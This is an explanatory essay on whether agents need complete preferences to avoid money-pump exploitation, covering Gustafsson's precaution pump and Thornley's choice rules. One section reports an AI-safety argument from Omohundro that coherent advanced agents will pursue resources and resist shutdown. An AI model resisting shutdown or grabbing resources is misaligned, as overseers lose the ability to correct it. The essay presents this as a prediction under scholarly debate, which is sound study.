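# Whether an agent needs complete preferences to avoid exploitation, and whether practical exploitability is the right test

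## Preferences, preferential gaps and money pumps

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when outcomes may be uncertain. Its standard form assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Real agents often seem to have incomplete preferences. For example, a student who could train as a lawyer or as a musician may prefer neither career and still deny that they are equally good, because a slightly higher salary in one would not decide the choice.

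A long-running argument holds that an agent with incomplete preferences is open to exploitation. Some possible series of trades, each acceptable to the agent on its own, would leave it with something worse than it could have kept. Economists, philosophers and, more recently, AI safety researchers disagree about whether this possibility shows that preferences ought to be complete, or whether it matters only how likely anyone is to lead the agent into such a series.

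### Indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means that X is at least as preferred as Y. It may hold between two options in one direction, both or neither, and these cases define the other preference relations.

| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | The agent's attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strictly prefers X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strictly prefers Y | Y ≻ X |
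| yes | yes | is indifferent | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | has a preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness excludes the bottom row. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a short book defending the axiom, uses these definitions.

An observer can't tell from a single choice whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a preferential gap. In either case, an agent that has to choose will take one of them, perhaps by tossing a coin. The difference appears when someone slightly improves one option (a sweetening) or worsens it (a souring).

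An agent who has no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement or worsening of one option, however small, creates a preference. For example, an agent who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer the first pot if a bill is added to it, and the second if a bill is removed from the first. If the agent has a preferential gap, some changes like these don't create a preference. An agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if choosing the egg also means gaining or losing a dollar. A large enough improvement, such as adding a million dollars to the egg, might still close the gap.

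Without this test, the distinction between gaps and indifference would only be a matter of labels. Gustafsson points out that one could take an agent with complete preferences, relabel every indifference as a gap, and get an agent no more exploitable than before. He therefore requires a gap to be insensitive to some souring, and counts a pair as indifferent if the slightest souring would create a preference.

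A preferential gap is also different from a comparison the agent has not yet made. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. An agent can therefore have complete preferences without having compared every pair of options, just as a pocket calculator can add numbers without storing the sum of every pair. On this account, an agent has a gap between two options only if, on comparing them, it would rank neither at least as high as the other.

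### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Completeness owes its importance to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some known probability. (A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome.) The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent ranks any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
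- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. What the two lotteries share makes no difference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to Y. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for the second bar, violates this axiom.

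An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of a number to each outcome o, such that

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If u gives a holiday 10, a bicycle 6 and nothing at all 0, then an even chance of the holiday comes to 5, and the agent takes the bicycle.

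The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences and leaves open how the agent arrives at them. One machine might store a number for each outcome, multiply by the probabilities and pick the largest total. Another might run on habits and rules of thumb that happen to yield the same preferences. The function u represents both machines' preferences, but only the first machine computes it. So even a proof that some agent must act as if it had a utility function would not show that the agent contains one. The philosophers Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) drew a related distinction between preferences and behaviour in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. They thought it more plausible to treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them.

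The theorem also involves no trades or losses. An agent that breaks an axiom has no utility function of this kind, but whether it loses anything as a result is a separate question, which money pumps bear on.

### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced completeness rather tentatively. They ask the reader to accept "for the moment" a person whose system of preferences is "all-embracing and complete" (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*). Davidson and colleagues wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They kept the axiom but required only that the options within a given set be comparable. Someone may rank the options within each of two overlapping sets without being able to compare every option in one with every option in the other.

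The modern debate starts with Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. In his view, none of them describes real people accurately, but all except completeness are easy to accept as standards for a rational agent. In a 1964 correction with the same title, he reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. He showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if one strengthens the theory's Archimedean assumption, which is related to continuity.

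### One utility function or several

A single utility function cannot represent a gap, the relation in the bottom row of the table, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. If u gives either the egg or the album a larger number, the agent prefers that option and there is no gap. If u gives them equal numbers, then it gives the egg plus a dollar a higher number than the album, so the agent must prefer the egg plus a dollar, which by assumption it does not.

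A set of functions does better. Suppose that the agent weighs the egg and the album in two ways, one of them more mercenary than the other, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Option | Mercenary function | Sentimental function |
|---|---|---|
| A+ (egg plus a dollar) | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| A (egg) | 10 | 5 |
| A- (egg minus a dollar) | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| B (album) | 6 | 8 |

Let the agent weakly prefer X to Y only when both functions give X at least as high an expected utility. Both rank A+ above A and A above A-, so the agent strictly prefers A+ to A and A to A-. But the two functions rank the album, B, and the egg in opposite orders, and adding or subtracting a dollar doesn't change either order. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between B and each version of the egg.

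The same rule applies to lotteries. In an example of Aumann's that Gustafsson retells, someone compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. If coffee is likely, they prefer the cocoa; if coffee is unlikely, they prefer the lottery. There need not be one exact probability at which the preference flips. Suppose two utility functions both assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.7. A lottery with probability p of coffee has expected utility 1 − p. Below p = 0.3 both functions favour the lottery, and above p = 0.6 both favour the cocoa. Between 0.3 and 0.6 the functions disagree, so the person has a preferential gap.

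*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) drops completeness but keeps the other standard axioms for preferences over lotteries. Dubra and colleagues proved that when the prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does, a set of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions represents such preferences, and that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) also allows the agent's probabilities to be imprecise. Nau used a set of functions that combine probability with utility, and this set shrinks to a single function when preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore still be described using expected utility, with a set of functions in place of a single one.

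The interpretation of the set is less settled, and it affects how one regards the gap. Nau mentions that the set could represent several people whose preferences disagree, limits on an agent's ability to tell options apart, or an observer's partial information about what the agent prefers. In the last case, the agent's own preferences may have no gap. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, suggest that several utility functions can express a person's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through. A gap of that sort might close on reflection, whereas one between the egg and the album might remain however long the agent reflects.

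### Money pumps

A money pump is a sequence of choices that leaves an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. The classic example involves cyclic preferences, not incomplete ones. In Davidson and colleagues' version, a department head offers Mr. S. a choice of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full, because the difference in salary is then large enough to outweigh rank. The department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move from associate to full. He then offers to move Mr. S. back to assistant, which Mr. S. prefers to full.

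Davidson and his co-authors credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. According to Gustafsson, the phrase "money pump" came ten years later. He also doubts that the 1955 story was meant to prove exactly what people now use it for. The story's immediate point was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three posts, because whichever he picks, he prefers another.

If Mr. S. knows every offer in advance, he can see where the trades lead and avoid exploitation by stopping partway, in a post he prefers to his original one. If he does not know, his loss may reflect the department head's better information rather than a fault in his preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up from the start.

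A pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* meets that requirement. In a version adapted to Mr. S., he starts with the full professorship. The department head will first offer to leave him alone for a small fee. If Mr. S. refuses, the department head will offer the associate post in exchange for the full one, and if he refuses that too, the assistant post. Mr. S. reasons backwards. He would accept the last offer, since he prefers the assistant post to the full one. Refusing the middle offer therefore leads to the assistant post, and he prefers associate to assistant, so he would accept the middle offer. Refusing to pay the fee therefore leads to the associate post, and he prefers the full professorship, less a small fee, to that. So he pays at once, knowing which offers would follow, even though he could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three.

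The pump for preferential gaps is simpler. Gustafsson, who takes it from the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls it the single-souring money pump. The agent starts with A, the egg, and knows both of the offers to come:

```
Choice 1 ---- keep A ----------------------------> A
    |
    +---- swap A for B ----> Choice 2 ---- keep B ----------> B
                                 |
                                 +---- swap B for A- -------> A-
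```

The agent has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A-, so its preferences give it no reason to refuse either swap on its own. If it makes both, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less. This plan is dominated, because it is worse than keeping A in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The sentimental function above ranks B over A and the mercenary one ranks A- over B, but both rank A- below A.

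An agent that is indifferent between two options avoids this money pump. If the two ten-dollar pots replace the egg and the album, the agent may swap one pot for the other, but it will refuse to swap back for a pot of nine dollars because it strictly prefers ten. The pump requires a preferential gap, in which the agent still has no preference between the options after one is made slightly worse.

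### Loss that is required, permitted or likely

The two pumps differ in whether the agent's preferences require each step. Mr. S. has to pay because his preferences, with a little foresight, rule out the alternative at each point, which makes the pump forcing. The pump involving the egg is non-forcing, since the owner could have kept the egg, or stopped at the album, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson traces this distinction to a 2010 paper he wrote with Nicolas Espinoza. He concedes that non-forcing pumps are poor ways to make money, since the exploiter may end up having merely traded an album for an egg.

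So when someone calls a set of preferences exploitable, it is worth asking which of three claims they mean.

| Claim about the loss | Mr. S. and the upfront fee | The egg and the album |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's preferences require it | yes | no |
| The agent's preferences permit it | yes | yes |
| It is likely in the agent's circumstances | depends on the department head | depends on who is trading, and on how the agent picks |

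The upper two rows concern formal vulnerability, meaning whether there is some possible sequence of choices in which the agent would, or might, pursue a dominated plan. A decision tree and a list of the agent's preferences are enough to settle that. The bottom row concerns practical exploitability, which also depends on facts about the world. Suppose that the owner of the egg tosses a fair coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice. It ends with A- in a quarter of its encounters with the pump. If it meets the pump once in a thousand days of trading, and the souring costs a dollar, its expected loss is 0.025 cents a day. With the same preferences, it would expect to lose more if the stakes were higher or if someone went looking for such agents.

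Some participants regard that sum as beside the point. *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that the probability of ever meeting a pump is irrelevant because there is no rational luck, meaning that whether an agent is rational should not depend on the situation it happens to be in. That principle applies to preferences that force a violation of rationality in some possible situation, but in the single-souring pump the agent is only permitted, not forced, to make the trades that leave it worse off. Gustafsson therefore uses this pump only as a step towards one that does force a violation, while his critics look for a rule of choice that would forbid those trades.

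## The case that avoiding sure loss requires complete preferences

The single-souring pump never requires the egg's owner to make the losing trades, so it does not by itself show that avoiding sure loss requires complete preferences. Gustafsson first tries to show that a rational agent would refuse the first swap, then builds a second pump in which the same caution costs the agent a dollar.

### Why the first swap would be irrational

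Gustafsson's main assumption, the Principle of Unexploitability, is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. This implies that making both swaps in the single-souring pump is irrational, but it leaves open whether either swap is irrational on its own.

The step from a permitted loss to an irrational choice comes from what he calls the Principle of Rational Decomposition. Suppose that nothing is wrong with an agent's beliefs and preferences, and that it makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality. Then at least one of those choices is itself irrational. Two further assumptions determine which one:

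- Decision-Tree Separability: whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. By the time of the second offer, the owner can no longer keep the egg for free. It has to choose between the album and the egg less a dollar, and it prefers neither, so neither choice is irrational.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether an option is rational now doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. It may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

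Given Separability, the first swap must be the irrational one. Given Future-Choice Independence, it is irrational even if the owner would have kept the album. The resulting rule of precaution is that an agent should not give up X for a later choice between Y and a slightly worse X unless it prefers Y to the worse X.

Gustafsson also appeals to regret. An agent that ends up with the egg less a dollar has no reason to regret the second swap, because it gave up only an album it didn't prefer. It does have reason to regret the first swap, in which it gave up something it prefers to what it now has. In a 2016 paper, Gustafsson held the weaker view that the first swap is irrational only if the agent goes on to make the second. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on later events.

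### The precaution pump

An owner who follows the precaution rule keeps the egg and escapes the single-souring pump. Gustafsson's next pump is aimed at owners of this kind. It consists of four offers, all known in advance:

```
Offer 1 ---- accept ----> egg less $1
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 2 ---- accept ----> egg less $2
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 3 ---- accept ----> album
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 4 ---- accept ----> album less $1
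   |
 refuse ----------------> egg
```

As before, a dollar or two makes no difference to the gap between egg and album. The owner reasons backwards:

1. At offer 4 it might choose either the egg or the album less a dollar.
2. At offer 3 it can have the album. Refusing might lead to the album less a dollar, and could at best lead to the egg, which it doesn't prefer to the album. The precaution rule requires it to take the album.
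3. At offer 2 the choice is therefore between the egg less two dollars and the album. It might choose either.
4. At offer 1 it can have the egg less a dollar. Refusing might lead to the egg less two dollars, and could at best lead to the album, which it doesn't prefer to the egg less a dollar. The precaution rule requires it to pay.

The owner pays a dollar for an egg that it could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. If it refuses to pay, it breaks the precaution rule instead. Either way, it violates a supposed requirement of rationality. Gustafsson rejects rational luck, so he concludes that the owner's preferences are irrational in every situation. A longer version of the pump, with many rounds and gradually changing payments, would make the owner pay a large sum at the start.

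Gustafsson does not assume that the owner should expect to choose rationally at offers it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Suppose that the owner could reach all four offers without any irrational choice. Then it can trust its own reasoning at each of them, and the precaution rule makes it irrational to refuse offer 3. But then it could not have reached offer 4 rationally, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning shows that the owner cannot rationally reach offer 3, and then that it cannot rationally reach offer 2, so refusing offer 1 is irrational.

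The argument also requires gaps to be symmetrical. If the owner remains undecided when the egg is made slightly worse, the owner must also remain undecided when the album is made slightly worse in some way. This seems reasonable in most cases, but an exception might be an agent who cannot compare existing with never having existed, since it is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. Gustafsson sets such cases aside by considering only outcomes that the agent could face in some decision.

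### Testing the precaution rule

The precaution rule has the awkward consequence of making the first swap irrational even when it can't leave the owner a dollar poorer. Suppose the owner always keeps what it has when its preferences don't settle a choice, and knows this about itself. If it swaps the egg for the album, it will certainly refuse the second swap, so it ends up with something it likes no less than the egg.

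Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumption about what the agent expects, so certainty about the later choice cannot weaken it. He suggests that the case seems puzzling because we are tempted to think the owner would be irrational to abandon its habit at the second offer, a thought that conflicts with Separability. His reply is logically correct. But when premises imply that a swap is irrational even though the agent knows it to be harmless, that is some evidence against those premises.

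The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample to Rational Decomposition in which the agent is undecided between two complete rankings, such as those of the sentimental and mercenary functions. One ranking supports the first swap, the other supports the second, and neither supports making both. Making both swaps would then be irrational, although neither swap is irrational on its own. Gustafsson objects that the agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz suggests repairing the example by making the agent wrongly confident that it would stop at the album.

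Gustafsson's main defence of Decomposition also applies to the repaired example. If a requirement prohibits a sequence of choices but none of the choices in it, then it never requires the agent to choose differently. If it does rule out the last choice, because that choice would complete the sequence, then that choice is irrational and Decomposition is true after all.

I find this defence of Decomposition fairly strong, but it shifts the burden to Separability.

 

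Someone can accept Decomposition and say that the second swap is the irrational one, because the owner has already turned down the egg. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) proposes a choice rule of this kind. Gustafsson rejects it as a form of resolute choice, the policy of sticking to an earlier plan. He defends Separability by arguing that the egg is a sunk cost by the time of the second offer. In an online reply to Thornley, he wrote that nothing available at that point dominates the egg less a dollar, so the agent then has no reason to rule it out.

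The precaution pump also relies on more than the irrationality of being exploited. An agent is exploited when it pays for something it could have kept by refusing to trade. At offer 3, the precaution rule protects the owner from paying a dollar for the album, which it never owned. Gustafsson therefore assumes more broadly that it is irrational to pass up X and then choose a slightly worse version of X, whether or not one started with X. Elsewhere he denies that choosing something worse than one could have had is always a sign of irrationality, since agents with faultless preferences can do so in an endless series of trades. The two claims are compatible because the broader assumption covers only sequences of two choices. But that assumption is appealing because such a sequence is wasteful, whether or not anyone is exploiting the agent.

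The loss in this pump also depends on the owner's foresight. A myopic owner, who judges each trade alone, refuses the first two offers because it prefers the whole egg. If it tosses a fair coin for each of the other two, it ends with the album half the time, the album less a dollar a quarter of the time and the egg a quarter of the time. The owner never ends up paying to keep the egg, though it sometimes gets the album less a dollar when it could have had the album without losing the dollar. Gustafsson regards myopic choice as a mistake, so in his view this doesn't defend preferential gaps. But it shows that an owner with these preferences is forced to pay only if it also follows the precaution rule.

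### Why the other axioms depend on completeness

Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. All of these arguments assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle. Gustafsson creates a cycle by replacing A with A-, a slightly worse version that the agent still prefers to B. Because the agent is indifferent between A and C, it prefers C to A-. It therefore prefers A- to B, B to C and C to A-, so the money pump used on Mr. S. also works on this agent.

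If the agent has a preferential gap between A and C, the method fails. Making A slightly worse may not close the gap, so the agent need not prefer C to A-, and no cycle appears. A cruder money pump might let the agent pick C over A, then charge it a penny to move to B and another to move to A. But an agent that knows the offers in advance can see that picking C leads to A minus two pennies, so it picks A at the start. Gustafsson therefore has to rule out gaps before he can rule out every violation of transitivity.

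His argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes those two and independence. Only his argument against cycles does not assume completeness. So if the precaution pump fails to establish completeness, his arguments for the other three axioms fail too. Thornley draws this conclusion, and suspects that earlier, less careful arguments for those axioms fail for the same reason.

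### A possible loss as a sign of inconsistency

Holders of this view treat a money pump as a sign of inconsistency rather than a forecast, so they count a loss that may never happen. This interpretation goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on degrees of belief, and Brian Skyrms and David Christensen developed it. They hold that a set of bets that guarantees a loss reveals an inconsistency the person already had, whether or not anyone ever offers the bets.

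*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates this with a person who gives a coin a 60% probability of landing heads and a 70% probability of landing tails. Someone offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they are certain to lose a fifth of an apple. The trade shows that they value the same thing, 0.8 apples for sure, at 0.8 under one description and 1.04 under another, which would be a fault even if nobody ever offered the trade.

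Cyclic preferences fit this reading fairly well, since whichever post Mr. S. picks, he prefers another. Adrian Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, criticises Gustafsson's earlier attempt to state the problem at a single moment, and argues that money pumps and cyclical choice by their nature involve a sequence. Even so, Mr. S.'s preferences conflict before he makes any trade.

It is harder to say what is inconsistent about the owner's preferences between the egg and the album. If the owner is offered the egg, the egg less a dollar and the album all at once, it takes the egg or the album and never the egg less a dollar. It doesn't value anything in two ways, and the mercenary and sentimental functions together describe its preferences without contradiction. The single-souring pump shows that two choices, each acceptable alone, are unacceptable together. The owner could correct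 this fault in how it chooses over time without ranking the egg against the album.

The precaution pump shows a conflict between the gap and a set of rules about choice, including Separability. Gustafsson resolves it by giving up the gap, but someone who thinks that gaps are reasonable can give up Separability instead. With the coin, by contrast, the double valuation remains whatever rules of choice one adopts. The inconsistency reading therefore explains why a merely possible loss could matter, but it supports the case against cycles better than the case for completeness.

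### From a norm to a prediction about AI

AI safety researchers have used similar arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent that avoids vulnerabilities, meaning ways of losing resources without benefit, must have preferences that a utility function can represent. Writers in this tradition often infer that advanced systems will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

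Yudkowsky's essay describes a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that avoids dominated strategies must look, from the outside, as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. In one example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than when she started. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Setting aside options too large for the remaining budget, the administrator must act as if each life had a consistent price, or else reallocating the money would save more lives.

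This reasoning counts somewhat against preferential gaps. Suppose a collector owns an egg and an album. In the morning one dealer offers another album for the egg, and in the afternoon a second dealer offers another egg and a dollar for the album. The collector has a preferential gap in each case, so it declines both offers. Accepting both would have left it with an egg, an album and a dollar. An agent that refuses to trade whenever it is undecided can therefore be as wasteful as one that trades too freely. If it knew of both offers, it could avoid the waste by comparing whole plans, without first deciding whether eggs are better than albums.

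In the essay, Yudkowsky doesn't consider gaps in preferences. When he counts the consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, he lists six strict orders and adds in a note that indifference would allow more. He calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says that none of them is a proof. For the real argument, he refers the reader to a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald.

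Thornley points out that Gustafsson's Separability is a norm about which choices are rational, whereas the AI argument needs a prediction that sufficiently advanced agents' choices won't depend on options they can no longer reach. One advanced agent that reliably took account of options it had turned down would be a counterexample to the prediction. It wouldn't refute the norm, because the agent might be irrational, and Gustafsson notes in his replies that many people may be. He also sees no reason why looking only at the options ahead should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

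### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley went through the results that people cite as coherence theorems and found none stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

| Result | Where it starts | What it establishes | Does it concern dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Axioms on preferences, including completeness | A utility function represents the preferences | No |
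| Savage; Bolker-Jeffrey | Other sets of axioms on preferences | A similar representation, with probabilities derived from the preferences | No |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | The beliefs behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief and betting | Incoherent beliefs allow a guaranteed loss | Yes, but they constrain only beliefs |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | Undominated policies maximise expected utility | Yes |

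He also criticises Omohundro's derivation for leaving out completeness and continuity. The derivation assumes that ruling out cycles gives a full ranking of the options, which it does not do without completeness.

Wald's theorem comes closest to what the AI argument needs. It concerns policies, which settle what an agent does in each set of circumstances. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. The theorem, as Thornley states it, is that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. Take three policies for a day that may turn out wet or dry, with utilities chosen for illustration:

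| Policy | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| No umbrella | 2 | 10 |
| Raincoat | 4 | 5 |

Tossing a fair coin between taking the umbrella and going without gives an expected 5 if it is wet and 7 if it is dry, which beats the raincoat either way. No probability of rain makes the raincoat best. The umbrella is best if the probability is above one half, and going without is best if it is below. On a graph with expected value in wet weather on one axis and in dry weather on the other, the undominated policies lie along the upper right edge of the region that the policies and their mixtures fill. A straight line touches that edge at each undominated policy, and its slope gives the probabilities of wet and dry.

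Drawing the graph requires the agent's utilities. Suppose that when it is wet, one policy yields the egg and another yields the album. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album has no single utility for each, so there are no points to plot, no line and no probabilities. Wald's theorem therefore cannot show that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences, because it assumes completeness.

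A related argument does apply to agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose that the mercenary and sentimental functions describe the owner's preferences, that the list of available plans is finite and that the owner can randomise among them. Each plan then has two expected utilities, which can be plotted on the two axes of the graph. By the same geometry, any undominated plan maximises some weighted average of the two functions. In the single-souring pump, keeping the egg is best if the mercenary function has enough weight, and stopping at the album is best if the sentimental one does. The egg less a dollar is not best under any weighting. An observer could thus describe the owner's choice of any one undominated plan as maximising expected utility, which is part of what Yudkowsky claims. But the owner may act on different weights in the next problem, and its preferences remain incomplete.

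In an online exchange with Thornley, Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing premise. Whenever an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would not object because it had no preference. He argued that this, together with Wald's theorem, gives at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that an agent can lack a preference between two goods and still decline some swaps. The disagreement is therefore about whether the agent may take into account what it has already turned down.

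Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems, and produced a small one. For any two possible worlds w and v, let A(w, v) be the amount of money an agent would pay to move from w to v. Suppose that no one can pump the agent for money, meaning that its payments never add up to more than zero over a sequence of moves that returns to the starting world. Then if A(w₁, w₂) and A(w₂, w₃) are both positive, A(w₃, w₁) must be negative. Otherwise the three payments would add up to more than zero, and the agent would have paid to go in a circle.

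Shah himself noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the function A gives an exact price for every move. An agent that cannot compare an egg with an album may have no such price. The conclusion is also weaker than completeness. Suppose an owner wants five dollars to move from the egg to the album, and also five dollars to move back. Both prices are then minus five, and an exploiter who trades the owner there and back loses ten dollars. The theorem doesn't exclude this reluctance to trade in either direction, which is roughly how a preferential gap might look in practice. Thornley accepted that Shah had proved a theorem, but replied that it rules out only cycles.

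By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Shah thought that an English summary of a theorem need not list every assumption, and that others had already questioned the completeness assumption. He also thought that coherence theorems alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous, because one must also argue that AI systems will have goals. Thornley accepted that someone trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser, but he denied that money pumps make it likely that a powerful agent built with incomplete preferences will later complete them.

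## The case that a choice rule can protect incomplete preferences

Thornley and others who defend preferential gaps accept the money-pump test. They agree that an agent that knows every offer in advance shouldn't end up with something worse than it could have had, and they don't excuse a loss because it is unlikely. But they think the owner can pass this test without ranking the egg against the album, as long as it has a rule for choosing when its preferences leave the choice open.

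Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has turned down some option X will not later choose any option it strictly disprefers to X. In the single-souring pump, the owner can swap the egg for the album because it has not yet turned anything down. When it is then offered the egg less a dollar, it has already turned down the whole egg, which it strictly prefers. The policy therefore rules out the second swap, and the owner keeps the album. The owner does not give up anything it prefers by doing so, because it never preferred the egg less a dollar to the album. It may end with the egg or the album, but not with the egg less a dollar.

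### Why the policy never conflicts with a preference

The policy would be a poor defence of the owner's preferences if it sometimes made the owner refuse something it wanted more. Thornley proves that this cannot happen, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now.

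In the simplest case, the agent can take X at once or move on to a choice between Y and Z. The proof is by contradiction:

1. The agent foresees the choice between Y and Z, so it moves on only if at least one of them is not strictly worse than X.
2. Suppose that the policy then makes it act against a preference. The policy excludes Y, because the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and so leaves it with Z, although the agent strictly prefers Y to Z.
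3. By transitivity, the agent strictly prefers X to Z.
4. Both Y and Z are then strictly worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

Longer sequences work in the same way. If the policy excludes Y because the agent turned down something better, it also excludes everything worse than Y. The policy will always allow the agent at least one choice if the agent aims from the start for an outcome that is not worse than any other. A finite set of outcomes with transitive strict preferences always contains such an outcome.

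The agent can do that only if it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the owner swaps the egg for the album, expecting to keep the album, and the dealer then takes it back and offers only the egg less one dollar or the egg less two. The policy excludes both. Thornley blames a loss of this kind on the owner's ignorance, not on its preferences.

### Missing a gain

Thornley's claim that his policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness is too strong, as the precaution pump shows. In that pump, the owner can pay a dollar at the first offer to keep the egg, or refuse and face three more offers. The policy removes the reason for paying, because an owner that reached the fourth offer would already have turned down the album, and so wouldn't take the album less a dollar.

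However, the policy doesn't forbid the payment, because the owner hasn't turned anything down when the first offer is made. If it expects to take the album at the third offer, it is in effect choosing between the album and the egg less a dollar, and it has a preferential gap between those. It may therefore pay, even though it could have kept the egg without paying.

The same weakness is easier to see in the single-sweetening pump, where the last offer is a slightly better egg:

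```
Choice 1 ---- keep A ----------------------------> A
    |
    +---- swap A for B ----> Choice 2 ---- keep B ----------> B
                                 |
                                 +---- swap B for A+ -------> A+
```

An agent that trades only when it strictly prefers what it is offered avoids the single-souring pump, because it never gives up the egg. In the single-sweetening pump it also keeps the egg, but two swaps would have brought it the egg plus a dollar. It has lost nothing, but it has followed a dominated plan. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't yet turned anything down when it decides to keep the egg.

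Thornley's later proposal, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. An agent following it will not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that every one of its utility functions ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The table shows how this works with the mercenary and sentimental functions, giving each result's value on the two functions in that order. A second minus sign marks the loss of a second dollar.

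| Pump | Available results | Excluded | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A (10, 5), B (6, 8), A- (9.9, 4.9) | A- | A, B |
| Single-sweetening | A (10, 5), B (6, 8), A+ (10.1, 5.1) | A | B, A+ |
| Precaution | A (10, 5), A- (9.9, 4.9), A-- (9.8, 4.8), B (6, 8), B- (5.9, 7.9) | A-, A--, B- | A, B |

The Caprice Rule includes Thornley's original policy and also forbids the agent from settling for anything strictly worse than what it will be able to get later. In the single-sweetening pump, both remaining sequences begin with the swap for the album, so the owner must make that swap, even though its preferences between the egg and the album don't determine which to choose. In the precaution pump, it must refuse to pay.

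An agent that follows the rule still doesn't behave as if it had a single utility function. It always takes A+ over A, but between A and B it sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, and its choices between A+ and B vary in the same way. No single function fits this pattern, for the same reason that none can represent a preferential gap. There is a separate dispute about whether a long series of choices under the rule would gradually commit the agent to a definite ranking.

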